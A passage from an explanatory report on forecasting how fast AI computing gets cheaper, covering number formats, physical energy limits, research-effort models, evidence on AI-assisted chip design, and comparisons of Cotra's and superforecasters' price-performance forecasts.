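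Memory offers more room for savings, since it accounts for up to 63% of component spending. Stacking it directly on the logic would shorten the wires and save energy, but heat would have to escape through more layers. Putting more memory on the logic die has become less attractive because TSMC's standard memory cell is the same size on N3E as on N5. N3E wafers are more expensive, so each stored bit costs more.

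### Number formats after FP4

An FP4 number can take only eight sizes, from 0 to 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To make these numbers usable, Nvidia's version stores an extra 8-bit scale factor for every 16 of them, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. A 2-bit format would have four possible values, and a 1-bit format would have two. Even if neural networks ran well at one bit, only two halvings from four bits would remain, for a gain of at most fourfold if each halving doubled speed as usual.

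The shift from FP16 on the V100 in 2017 to FP4 on the B200 in 2024 quadrupled peak speed, or 22% a year. Developers who still train models at 8 bits could double peak speed once more by moving to 4 bits, if their models stay accurate.

Shorter number formats speed up memory reads as much as arithmetic. Modal, a company that rents out GPUs, lists the B200 as able to do 281 operations for each byte it reads at 16 bits, 562 at 8 bits and 1,125 at 4 bits. That is about 560 operations per number read in every format, so workloads limited by either memory or arithmetic will lose this source of gains when formats stop shrinking.

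### The energy limit of ordinary chips

Nearly all modern chips use a type of circuit called CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated the most operations that such a chip could ever perform with one joule of energy. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

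Landauer's principle sets a theoretical minimum for the energy per switch. Erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but a transistor that works reliably needs at least ten times as much. To estimate the number of switches, Ho and colleagues started from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch during an operation. They allowed for up to 100 times as many switches to cover control circuits and other overheads.

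| Quantity | Range | Midpoint on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches, and wires, per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 to 190 | 49 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 |

At the midpoints of the ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which allows 9 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from those ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their figure is lower because the larger of the two energy terms mostly determines the total in each draw.

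They compared this limit with the H100 by assuming that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, because the size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. The limit then becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². One standard deviation either way gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

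Real chips gain less from shorter number formats than this assumes. The B200 is four times as fast at FP4 as at FP16, not the assumed 16 times. If its rated power is taken as 1,000 watts, it falls short of the limit by a factor of about 130 at FP16 and 520 at FP4.

Limits on energy efficiency are therefore unlikely to stop progress soon. Ho and colleagues cite a long-run rate for GPUs of one doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, the 207-fold gain would be reached in about 2043. Foundries contribute 12% to 15% a year of that improvement, so better designs would have to supply the rest.

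The price of electricity also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's price. At the efficiency limit, the electricity for each operation would cost about one two-thousandth of what the H100 hardware costs per operation today. Even if chips were free, computing couldn't get cheaper than that unless electricity did.

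Power costs would start to matter much sooner if Nvidia's margin collapsed. If an H100 sold for its estimated manufacturing cost of $5,300, the same $3,000 of electricity would be 36% of the combined cost of chip and electricity.

### How much of the 144-fold gain is left

In BOND's data-centre comparison, FP16 speed per dollar rises 4.6-fold from Volta, the generation Cotra started from, to Blackwell. Moving from FP16 to FP8 brings the gain to about ninefold, half the 18-fold gain she expected from better chips.

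Adding up the individual improvements gives less. Transistors became about 1.9 times cheaper, and FP8 contributed a factor of two. Operations per byte of memory traffic rose from 156 on the A100 to 295 on the H100, according to Modal. If communication was 75% of the cost, halving it for each operation made computation about 1.6 times cheaper. Together these improvements come to about sixfold, so the factor still to come from better chips is somewhere between two and three. Spread over the years from 2026 to 2040, the gains left on Cotra's list would be:

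| Gains included | Factor left | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips only | 2 to 3 | 5% to 8% |
| Also lower prices | 8 to 12 | 16% to 19% |
| Also longer use | 16 to 24 | 22% to 25% |

The first row is probably too low, because it counts only the gains that someone can foresee. Cotra's list stopped at 8-bit precision, and Nvidia was selling chips that supported 4-bit (FP4) precision by the end of 2024. The lower rows depend on sellers giving up a large part of their margin, which can happen only once. A forecaster who expects Nvidia to face little competition should choose an estimate closer to the first row.

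Cotra noted in her 2022 update, quoted by Hadshar, that large companies pay a half to a third of the rental price she had assumed, and that utilisation had risen from a third to perhaps a half. The discounts already existed in 2020, so correcting for them raises the starting level, not the growth rate. Higher utilisation did make computation cheaper, but utilisation can at most double from there.

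### Optical computing and other new hardware

In Cotra's model, FLOP per dollar can rise by six orders of magnitude by 2100. The 144-fold gain covers only 2.2 of them. Much of the rest would have to come from improvements nobody can yet describe or from a different kind of hardware. Cotra thought optical computing, which does arithmetic with light, was the closest alternative, with three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing further away.

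Reversible computing would avoid the limit that Ho and colleagues calculated, because it recovers most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat, but it would require substantially redesigning the devices. Quantum computers offer large speed-ups on certain problems, but nobody has shown that they would make training an ordinary neural network cheaper. Optical processors can multiply matrices using little energy, but converting signals between light and electronics uses much of the energy saved.

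Epoch AI points out that any of these would have to compete with silicon factories, which have had decades of investment. New chip technology also takes a long time to reach the market. Engineers began working on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints today's smallest circuits, in the 1980s, and foundries first used it for mass production around 2019. In the baseline, AI doesn't shorten such delays by much.

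Optical links, unlike optical processors, carry data between conventional chips and leave the arithmetic to silicon. Google has used optical switches to connect its TPUs since the v4, and Nvidia announced network switches with built-in optics in 2025. A baseline forecast should include these as ordinary improvements in communication, but its central estimate should exclude optical, reversible and quantum processors before about 2040. For later decades, a small chance that one of these processors succeeds is a reason to raise the top of the forecast range.

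## How much research effort progress needs, and what modest AI help adds

Engineers need more and more research to find the remaining gains. Keeping Moore's law going in 2014 took about 18 times as much research as in 1971. A simple model of that record implies that progress slows gradually if research stops growing, and that a better tool speeds it up only temporarily. If price-performance would otherwise grow 25% a year, AI that made all chip research 20% more productive would raise average growth to between 27% and 29% over the next decade. The published evidence on AI in chip design points to a smaller effect, and a slump in AI chip sales could cut research enough to cancel the gain.

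### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that transistor counts had doubled about every two years since 1971, but that the number of researchers needed for each doubling had risen more than 18-fold.

In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research effort by adding up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then dividing it by the average income of American men with a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates that the research budget could have hired, not a count of actual researchers. The budget includes money spent on laboratories and machines, and the measure grows only when the budget grows faster than wages.

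The size of the increase depends on which research counts towards Moore's law:

| Research counted | Increase, 1971–2014 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only the share that matches each firm's semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| All research at specialist chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel alone, by patent share | 347-fold | 13.6% |

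The Intel row mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. The increases in the other rows vary in size, but even in the lowest, research grew eightfold while transistor counts kept doubling at the same pace.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, disputes that ideas got "harder" to find. It argues that going from 32 million to 64 million times the density of 1970 is a far bigger step than the first doubling, so it's no surprise that it takes more people. That's a fair complaint about the word, but it makes little difference to a forecast of computing costs, because a buyer gains twofold from each doubling, however many transistors it adds.

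### What happens when research grows more slowly

Bloom and colleagues describe the pattern with a model that economists use for many kinds of research:

growth rate of A = a × S × A^(−b)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and a is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology improves. For A to grow at a steady rate, research has to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty:

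steady growth of A = growth of S ÷ b

The equations are simplest with continuous growth rates. On that basis, a doubling every two years is 35% a year (ln 2 ÷ 2) instead of the usual 41%, and an 18-fold increase in research over 43 years is 6.7% a year (ln 18 ÷ 43). Dividing about 7% by 35% gives b = 0.2, so each doubling of transistor counts makes the next one about 15% harder.

Most research gets harder much sooner than chip research does. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate b at 3.4. Chip research has needed such rapid growth in effort because the industry went through so many doublings, not because each one was unusually hard.

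If research effort grew only 3% a year, the growth rate of transistor counts would eventually settle at 15% a year (3% ÷ 0.2). In the model, the rate falls slowly, from 35% to 26% after ten years and 22% after twenty. If effort stopped growing altogether, the rate would fall to 21% after ten years and 15% after twenty, and would keep falling towards zero.

### A one-time gain of 20%

Suppose research effort keeps growing 7% a year, and a new tool suddenly makes every researcher 20% more productive. That has the same effect as hiring 20% more researchers. Transistor growth immediately rises from 35% to 42% a year, continuously compounded.

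The faster growth doesn't last, because it uses up the easier improvements sooner. Growth drifts back towards 35%, and about half the extra growth is gone within ten years. The lasting benefit is a higher level of technology. With b at 0.2, that level eventually reaches 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times what it would have been without the tool. Most of this gain arrives slowly, with the level 1.6 times as high after ten years and twice as high after twenty.

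In the model, 20% more research produces 20% more ideas in the same year, but in practice some of the extra researchers would duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues also tried a version in which ideas rise with the three-quarter power of research effort. In that version, the same tool raises growth to only 40%. The extra growth takes about 12 years to halve, however, and the eventual gain is still 2.5-fold.

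The eventual gain depends on the ratio of growth in technology to growth in research. That ratio was five from 1971 to 2014 and may be much lower now. TSMC's published plans imply density growth of only about 7% a year. If density growth stays that low and research still grows 7% a year, the ratio is about 1, and a 20% gain in productivity eventually raises density by only 20%.

### From transistors to computation per dollar

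All these figures concern transistor counts, not FLOP per dollar.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, fitted the same kind of model to FLOP per dollar. He estimates that each doubling of total hardware research spending to date has produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Bloom and colleagues measure research year by year, but the two descriptions are equivalent because A^b in their model rises in proportion to cumulative research, so A rises with cumulative research to the power 1/b. Five doublings per doubling means b = 0.2.

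The two estimates give the same b because both inputs differ between them by the same factor. In Davidson's figures, cumulative spending has recently grown only about 5% a year, and five times that is 25% a year compounded continuously, or 28% compounded annually. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* calls the estimates in its chapter on AI investment "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", so the exact match is not strong confirmation.

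Davidson also shows how slowly extra money takes effect. In his main scenario, companies and governments realise how valuable advanced AI would be, and annual spending on hardware research starts growing 17% a year. Growth in cumulative spending passes 10% a year only after about eight years. The scenario assumes rapid AI progress, so this surge is not part of the baseline. But because of the same delay, a cut in research would also take years to show up fully in prices.

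For the baseline, it helps to run the model on price-performance itself. Take ordinary growth of 25% a year, close to the recent trend in list prices, and suppose that research effort has been growing at a continuous 7% a year. Then b is about 0.31, and different futures for research give these averages:

| What happens to chip research | Average growth over 10 years | Average growth over 20 years |
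|---|---|---|
| Effort keeps growing 7% a year | 25% | 25% |
| Growth in effort slows to 3% a year | 21% | 19% |
| Effort stops growing | 18% | 15% |
| Effort grows 7%, and all research becomes 20% more productive at once | 29% | 28% |
| Effort grows 7%, and the 20% arrives evenly over ten years | 27% | 27% |
| Effort grows 7%, and half of research gains 20% over ten years | 26% | 26% |

The last row comes closest to describing a tool that helps some engineers and keeps improving slowly. In that row, AI adds about one percentage point. Whether research budgets keep growing matters several times as much.

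Flat research spending slows progress somewhat less under Davidson's parameters, because they start with a larger stock of past research relative to annual spending. If annual spending stayed level in his model, FLOP per dollar would grow by an average of 22% a year over ten years and 19% over twenty, compared with 28% today.

### How much chip research depends on AI sales

Davidson's full report estimates that the chip industry spent about $70 billion a year on research around 2021, when Nvidia spent about $4 billion. Nvidia reported spending more than $18 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Intel's research spending has grown much more slowly, from $13.4 billion in 2019 to $16.5 billion in 2024, or about 4% a year. Engineers' pay rises at roughly the same rate, so Intel's research effort barely grew by Bloom and colleagues' measure.

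Nobody reports how much chip research AI sales pay for. A rough way to estimate it is to assume that each company funds research from all its products in proportion to revenue. The figures below come from company accounts and statements for 2024, or the nearest fiscal year:

| Company | Research spending | AI share of revenue | Research paid for by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $12.9 billion | 88% (all data-centre sales) | $11.4 billion |
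| Intel | $16.5 billion | Under 1% | About zero |
| Broadcom | $9.3 billion | 24% | $2.2 billion |
| AMD | $6.5 billion | About 19% | $1.3 billion |
| TSMC | $6.4 billion | About 15% | $1.0 billion |
| Total | $51.6 billion | – | $15.9 billion |

By this estimate, AI paid for about 31% of the five companies' research in 2024. The share must be higher now, since AI sales have grown much faster than the rest of the market. Even in 2024, AI probably paid for well over 31% of the research relevant to AI chips, because much of Intel's budget went to PC processors and Broadcom's figure includes software.

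If AI sales fell enough to halve AI-funded research, total research effort at these companies would drop by about 15%. If effort then resumed growing 7% a year, price-performance would grow an average of 22% a year over the following decade instead of 25%. That loss of three percentage points is larger than the gain from a 20% improvement in tools that arrives over ten years.

Companies might not cut research that deeply. Nvidia could fund its current research from a much smaller business, since research takes only about a tenth of its revenue. But when demand falls, revenue and margins usually fall together, and Intel cut thousands of engineering jobs when its sales weakened in 2024 and 2025. A baseline in which AI spending levels off should therefore include slower growth in research effort than since 2020, even if no company cuts research.

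### AlphaChip and the argument over its results

The best-known attempt to design chips with AI is Google's AlphaChip, which works on floorplanning, the task of deciding where to place a chip's large blocks of memory and other ready-made circuits. A modern processor contains many of these blocks, and there are far too many possible arrangements to check them all. Good positions shorten the wires between blocks, which saves power and helps signals arrive on time.

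Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2021. A neural network places the blocks one at a time, and another program then fills in the smaller circuits around them. The system scores the finished layout by its estimated wire length, crowding and density. It learns from that score through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and trains on earlier designs before it starts on a new one. Google's researchers reported that it took under six hours to produce floorplans at least as good as those that took human engineers months.

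Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its TPUs. In 2024 it reported these average reductions in wire length, compared with layouts by its own engineers:

| TPU | Blocks that AlphaChip laid out | Reduction in wire length |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 10 | 3.2% |
| v5p | 15 | 4.5% |
| Trillium (v6e) | 25 | 6.2% |

These are the company's own figures, and other researchers dispute whether the method beats ordinary software. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the system from the paper and code released by Google. In their 2023 tests, a commercial tool and simulated annealing usually did better than the rebuilt system. Simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer harmful ones as it runs. A group inside Google had reached similar conclusions in 2022.

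Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, added in *The False Dawn* (2023) that the system started with block positions from commercial software, which the *Nature* paper hadn't made clear. *Nature* attached a note to the paper while it looked into the criticism. It removed the note in 2024 and published an addendum from Google's researchers.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They mainly object that the San Diego group skipped the practice on earlier designs, which is central to the method. They also say that the group used far less computing power, stopped training too soon, and tested old manufacturing processes. They say that leaving out the starting positions made no real difference. They point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing design software.

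The reply considerably weakens the San Diego results, because it isn't fair to test a learning system that hasn't practised. But outsiders still can't check Google's results on real TPUs, whose designs are secret. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is some evidence that its engineers found it worthwhile, though they could have chosen it to save time rather than to get better layouts.

The dispute makes little difference to a forecast of computing costs. Even if 6.2% shorter wires made the whole chip 6.2% better value, a far too generous assumption, the gain would equal about three months of progress at 25% a year.

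### AlphaEvolve and the software companies' claims

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, changes code instead of layouts. A language model proposes edits to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system builds on the best ones. This method works well when a computer can quickly check whether a change is an improvement.

In one case, the program was a circuit description for the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. AlphaEvolve found some bits the circuit didn't need. Google's engineers checked that the simplified circuit still gave correct answers and included the change in an upcoming chip. According to DeepMind's paper, the usual design software found the same unneeded bits later in the process. So the edit saved a little work, but the finished chip probably would have been much the same without it.

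AlphaEvolve's larger reported gains came from software. DeepMind says a new scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and faster code for one operation cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. These gains make better use of chips without improving their price-performance.

Other companies claim larger gains. Nvidia's researchers reported in 2022 that adders designed with reinforcement learning were 25% smaller than equally fast ones from standard software, and that the H100 contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way. Synopsys said in 2023 that customers of its AI design tool had reported threefold gains in productivity and up to 25% lower power. That power saving is a best case, and an adder is a very small part of a chip.

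OpenAI designed its own chip with Broadcom. In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models had found ways to greatly reduce chip area, but that human designers could have found them too with perhaps another month of work. If that's typical, AI mainly saves engineers time.

### What independent measurements show

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned commercial chip projects to work with or without AI. The closest evidence is from software development, which resembles the part of chip design where engineers write and test code.

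METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, although the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. A follow-up with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but METR considered it unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

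*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several surveys in which workers report much larger gains. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and staff at Anthropic reported about fourfold gains. The 2025 trial is a good reason to discount such reports, but its tools are now badly out of date. By late 2026, AI very likely makes programmers faster on many tasks. It is unclear how much of that speedup carries over to chips, where engineers spend much of their time checking because a mistake can cause months of delay and cost many millions of dollars.

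Broader industry data showed no sign of a boom in chip design before the latest tools arrived. In a 2024 survey by the Wilson Research Group for Siemens, which sells design software, only 14% of chip projects produced a working chip on the first manufacturing attempt, the lowest share in the survey's two decades. About 75% of projects were behind schedule. Designs had grown more complex faster than tools had improved. AI assistance may have offset some of that complexity without speeding up progress.

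### Why faster design doesn't build factories

Once engineers have designed a chip, the foundry has to make masks, which carry the circuit patterns, and then put each wafer through hundreds of steps, which takes three months or more for advanced chips. Engineers test the first samples and often have to correct mistakes and make another batch. Packaging, testing and mass production follow.

If AI shortened the design stage by a year, each new chip would arrive a year earlier. Buyers would get next year's price-performance this year, a one-time gain of 25% at the trend assumed above. The trend itself would speed up only if researchers also found improvements faster, and many of those improvements come from manufacturing.

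Cunningham and colleagues give a simple formula for a similar problem in AI algorithms, where progress needs two processes and AI improves only one of them. If the costs of the processes add up, overall efficiency A depends on the two separate efficiencies like this:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose that chip design and manufacturing research each account for half of the total effort. Making design research 20% more productive would raise overall research productivity by 9%. Doubling design productivity would raise it by 33%, and even if design took no effort, overall productivity would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", because the hard part soon becomes the bottleneck as the easy part progresses.

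Manufacturing research is slow because much of it consists of physical trials. To test a process change, an engineer has to run wafers, wait for the results, and find out why some chips failed. Software can suggest better experiments, but it can't make a furnace or an etching machine work much faster. New equipment takes even longer, since a supplier has to build each prototype and a foundry has to test it in production.

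Building a factory adds another delay of two to five years, according to Davidson's full report. Most of that time goes to permits, construction, clean rooms and installing machines, and better chip designs don't shorten any of it.

Some steps in manufacturing are mostly calculation, and computers can speed those up a lot. For example, foundries have to work out mask patterns that will print correctly despite the way light bends. Nvidia says its cuLitho software, which TSMC has adopted, uses GPUs to do overnight what used to take two weeks. But saving two weeks on a mask makes only a small difference to a project that lasts several years.

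Davidson's model includes a delay between research and new chips and treats physical equipment as a limit on research. He guesses that an unlimited number of human-level AI researchers, working with today's equipment, could speed up hardware research about 100-fold, but that scenario is far outside the baseline.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

A baseline that leaves out an AI feedback loop would be of little use if such a loop were already running. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the following product is greater than one:

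return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra AI capability from better algorithms

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. On that scale, the third term is about 6.5, so the product exceeds one if each extra index point increases research effort by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

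Their estimate for recent models is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is real, it works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold, but they also think the benefit per point is rising.

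In METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calculation as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result supports the view that AI progress was not yet sustaining itself in mid-2026, but it is much weaker evidence that this will still be true in 2028.

The calculation also covers only algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues leave a separate hardware sector to future work, but their condition is easy to adapt. Research has had a higher return in hardware than in algorithms, about 5 in Davidson's estimate or 3.2 with the price-performance figures above. If cheaper computing raises capability as much as better algorithms do, and spending stays constant, the hardware loop would sustain itself once each index point added 3% to 5% to chip research, compared with 15% for algorithms.

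Present tools probably don't reach that threshold. If AI had made chip research 20% more productive over the same 16 points, a generous reading of the evidence, each point would have added about 1.1%. The hardware loop's product would then be between 0.24 and 0.37. The hardware and algorithm loops reinforce each other, so their total matters. Adding 0.56 for algorithms, based on the 9% figure, brings the total to between 0.8 and 0.93. That is below one, but the margin is small given how uncertain the inputs are.

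Even if the total passed one, hardware would respond slowly, because research takes years to improve technology and factories take years to build. An acceleration would show up in algorithms long before it showed up in chip prices. In the baseline, AI capability rises only modestly. If each index point makes chip research 1.1% more productive, another ten points would make it about 12% more productive, less than the 20% gain that raised average growth by two to four percentage points.

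## Forecasts and scenario models, and how they have fared

In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, FLOP per dollar initially grows 32% a year. In 2022, a panel of forecasters with strong track records expected only 18%. Both forecasts underestimated FLOP per dollar in the mid-2020s, but its growth up to 2025 was close to Cotra's rate. Two scenario models from 2025 assume growth of 35% to 40% a year. In one, nearly all further growth in computation has to come from this improvement once AI spending levels off. Critics of that model disputed how much cheaper silicon itself will get, and less optimistic assumptions about this lower the model's growth rate from 40% to between 20% and 33%.

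### Cotra's curve

Cotra's hardware forecast has three inputs. A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and FLOP per dollar can't rise above 10²⁴ this century. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that she used a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling. In its standard form, the curve is:

FLOP per dollar = ceiling ÷ (1 + (ceiling ÷ start − 1) × e^(−rt))

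Here t is the number of years since 2025 and r is ln 2 ÷ 2.5, or about 0.28. The continuous growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − level ÷ ceiling). By 2050 the level is 4.1 × 10²⁰, only 0.04% of the ceiling, so until then Cotra's curve is almost the same as steady growth of 32% a year. The curve reaches half its ceiling around 2078, so the ceiling does matter over the century as a whole, where it lowers average growth to 22% a year.

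The curve rises 256-fold over twenty years. Cotra's list of foreseeable improvements came to 144-fold, so almost another doubling would have to come from improvements not on the list.

The 2.5-year doubling time is a compromise between two trends. Cotra thought that the slow decade from 2008 to 2018 was more informative than older data and probably reflected diminishing returns. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through several changes in hardware type, so she thought it wrong to extrapolate one slow decade several decades ahead. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's A100, new in 2020, fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years. She considered the forecast most solid up to about 2040.

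### The superforecasters' slower trend

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked for the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor in 2024, 2030 and 2050. Just over 30 superforecasters answered it, and Hadshar converted their answers into Cotra's units:

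| Forecast | FLOP per dollar at the start | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year | FLOP per dollar in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ (2025) | 2.5 | 32% | 4.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Superforecasters, median | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 4.1 | 18% | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Superforecasters, cheapest computing | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ (2024) | 2.6 | 31% | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Superforecasters, dearest computing | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 7.5 | 10% | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ |

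Each forecaster gave a range as well as a best guess. The last two rows use the group's median answers for the 5th and 95th percentiles of price. One row compares a low 2024 price with a low 2050 price, and the other compares a high 2024 price with a high 2050 price, which makes the forecasters look more certain about growth than they were. If both rows started from the median 2024 price, the same 2050 prices would imply growth of 7% to 34% a year.

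Much of the gap between 18% and 32% arises because the two forecasts measure different things. Cotra included the sixfold gain she expected from chips designed for AI. The tournament question asked about the retail price of raw speed, so its forecasters had no reason to include that gain. Removing it lowers Cotra's growth rate over twenty years from 32% to 21% a year, close to the superforecasters' median.

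The remaining disagreement is mostly about the more distant future. Cotra gave more weight to the chance that optical computing or some other new hardware will make computation much cheaper. Some superforecasters raised the same possibility, and others thought progress might return to its old pace of a tenfold gain every four or eight years. But many argued that prices had fallen more slowly since about 2010, that further progress would be harder, and that physical limits were approaching. They also mentioned weak demand for better chips, a shift of effort from arithmetic to memory, and a possible war over Taiwan.

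Two of these arguments need care in a baseline forecast. The scenario already assumes some weakness in demand, so a forecaster whose starting rate allows for it would count it twice by subtracting more. A war over Taiwan would raise prices sharply whether or not AI improved, but it would raise the price level rather than slow the rate of technical progress.

The quality of the tournament's answers is a bigger problem. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on a Wikipedia table that left out AI chips such as the H100, so they predicted prices worse than buyers could already get. This error does not affect the growth rate if they projected the outdated prices forward at a fixed rate. But if they estimated 2050 separately, their low starting point makes growth look faster than they expected, and the 18% is too high.

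The tournament's experts tended to give estimates closer to Cotra's across her inputs, but only 14 to 21 of them answered the relevant questions, and only five or six of those worked on AI.

### Forecasts that include a transformation

A forecast of hardware prices normally covers all futures, including those in which AI takes over chip research. One tournament team noted that advanced AI might lower prices dramatically and unpredictably. The baseline here assumes that AI improves only modestly, which excludes those futures, so a forecaster who thinks they are likely can't use an ordinary forecast as the baseline.

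The size of the problem depends on how likely the forecaster thinks a transformation is. Suppose that a transformation would always put FLOP per dollar above the forecaster's overall median, and that the chance of one by 2050 is p. The overall median is then not the middle of the remaining futures, but sits higher among them:

percentile among futures without a transformation = 50% ÷ (1 − p)

The next table applies this to the superforecasters' median of 18% a year, using a bell curve fitted to the logarithms of their 2050 range.

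| Chance of a transformation by 2050 | Where the overall median falls without one | Baseline growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 52nd percentile | 18% |
| 13% | 57th percentile | 17% |
| 25% | 67th percentile | 15% |
| 40% | 83rd percentile | 11% |

In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output is at least 15% above its previous high. They gave a 13% chance of AI that could cheaply replace human labour by then. The 13% figure is more relevant here because such AI could also replace chip engineers. Both probabilities cover the period to 2070, so the chances by 2050 must be lower. In effect, these forecasters predicted something very close to the baseline.

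By contrast, if a forecaster sees a 50% chance of a transformation by 2050, their overall median is almost no guide to the baseline. They would have to estimate separately what would happen if AI improved only modestly.

Averages are much more sensitive than medians to unlikely, extreme outcomes. If transformation had a 4% chance of happening and would bring 100 times as much FLOP per dollar, the expected FLOP per dollar in 2050 would be about five times the baseline average, while the median would hardly change.

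Removing the futures with advanced AI is only a partial solution, because cheap computing helps AI advance. If AI were still modest in 2050, that would suggest that chips had improved slowly. A forecaster describing the most likely slow-AI future should account for this, but someone who needs a hardware rate for a model of AI progress should not, because the rate would then already reflect the slow progress the model is meant to explain.

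The superforecasters may also have expected less AI than the baseline includes. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, with spending doubling only every 8.4 years. According to Hadshar, actual spending had passed $35 million by 2023. Even modestly useful AI would support a bigger chip market than one would expect from those figures, and therefore more research.

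Cotra's curve is a more direct baseline because she built it from past trends and a list of chip improvements, without any term for AI doing the research.

### The starting values against 2025 chips

In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. She corrected for company discounts and higher utilisation, as described earlier, and for the A100, which offered two to three times as many FLOP per dollar as her reference chip, the V100. Together these corrections would raise the estimate by a factor of 6 to 13.5, a range that includes her 9.5-fold increase.

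In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the best-value GPU gave about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and one reviewer of the forecasts projected this forward to about 6 × 10¹⁸ for 2025. Epoch AI's figure is ten times Cotra's original one and well above the top of the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024, which was 1.5 × 10¹⁸. But the earlier calculation for an H100 gave only 1.4 × 10¹⁸. The difference comes from assumptions about how the chip is used, as the next table shows. Except where noted, the table's figures are for four years of use at one-third of peak speed.

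| Hardware and assumptions | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| H100 at $30,000, FP32 without tensor cores | 9.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| H100, FP16, only two years of use | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| H100, FP16 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100, FP16, always at peak speed | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| RTX 5090 gaming card at its $1,999 list price, FP32 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Best-value Blackwell chip in the MIT data, FP16 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| The same Blackwell chip, FP8 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

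An H100 that always ran at peak speed would match Epoch AI's figure, and one that lasted only two years would match the superforecasters' median. Number formats matter even more, because a gaming card gives over twenty times as much FP32 speed per dollar as an H100. Such a card counts as a "widely used processor", so the tournament question could have had very different answers depending on the chip.

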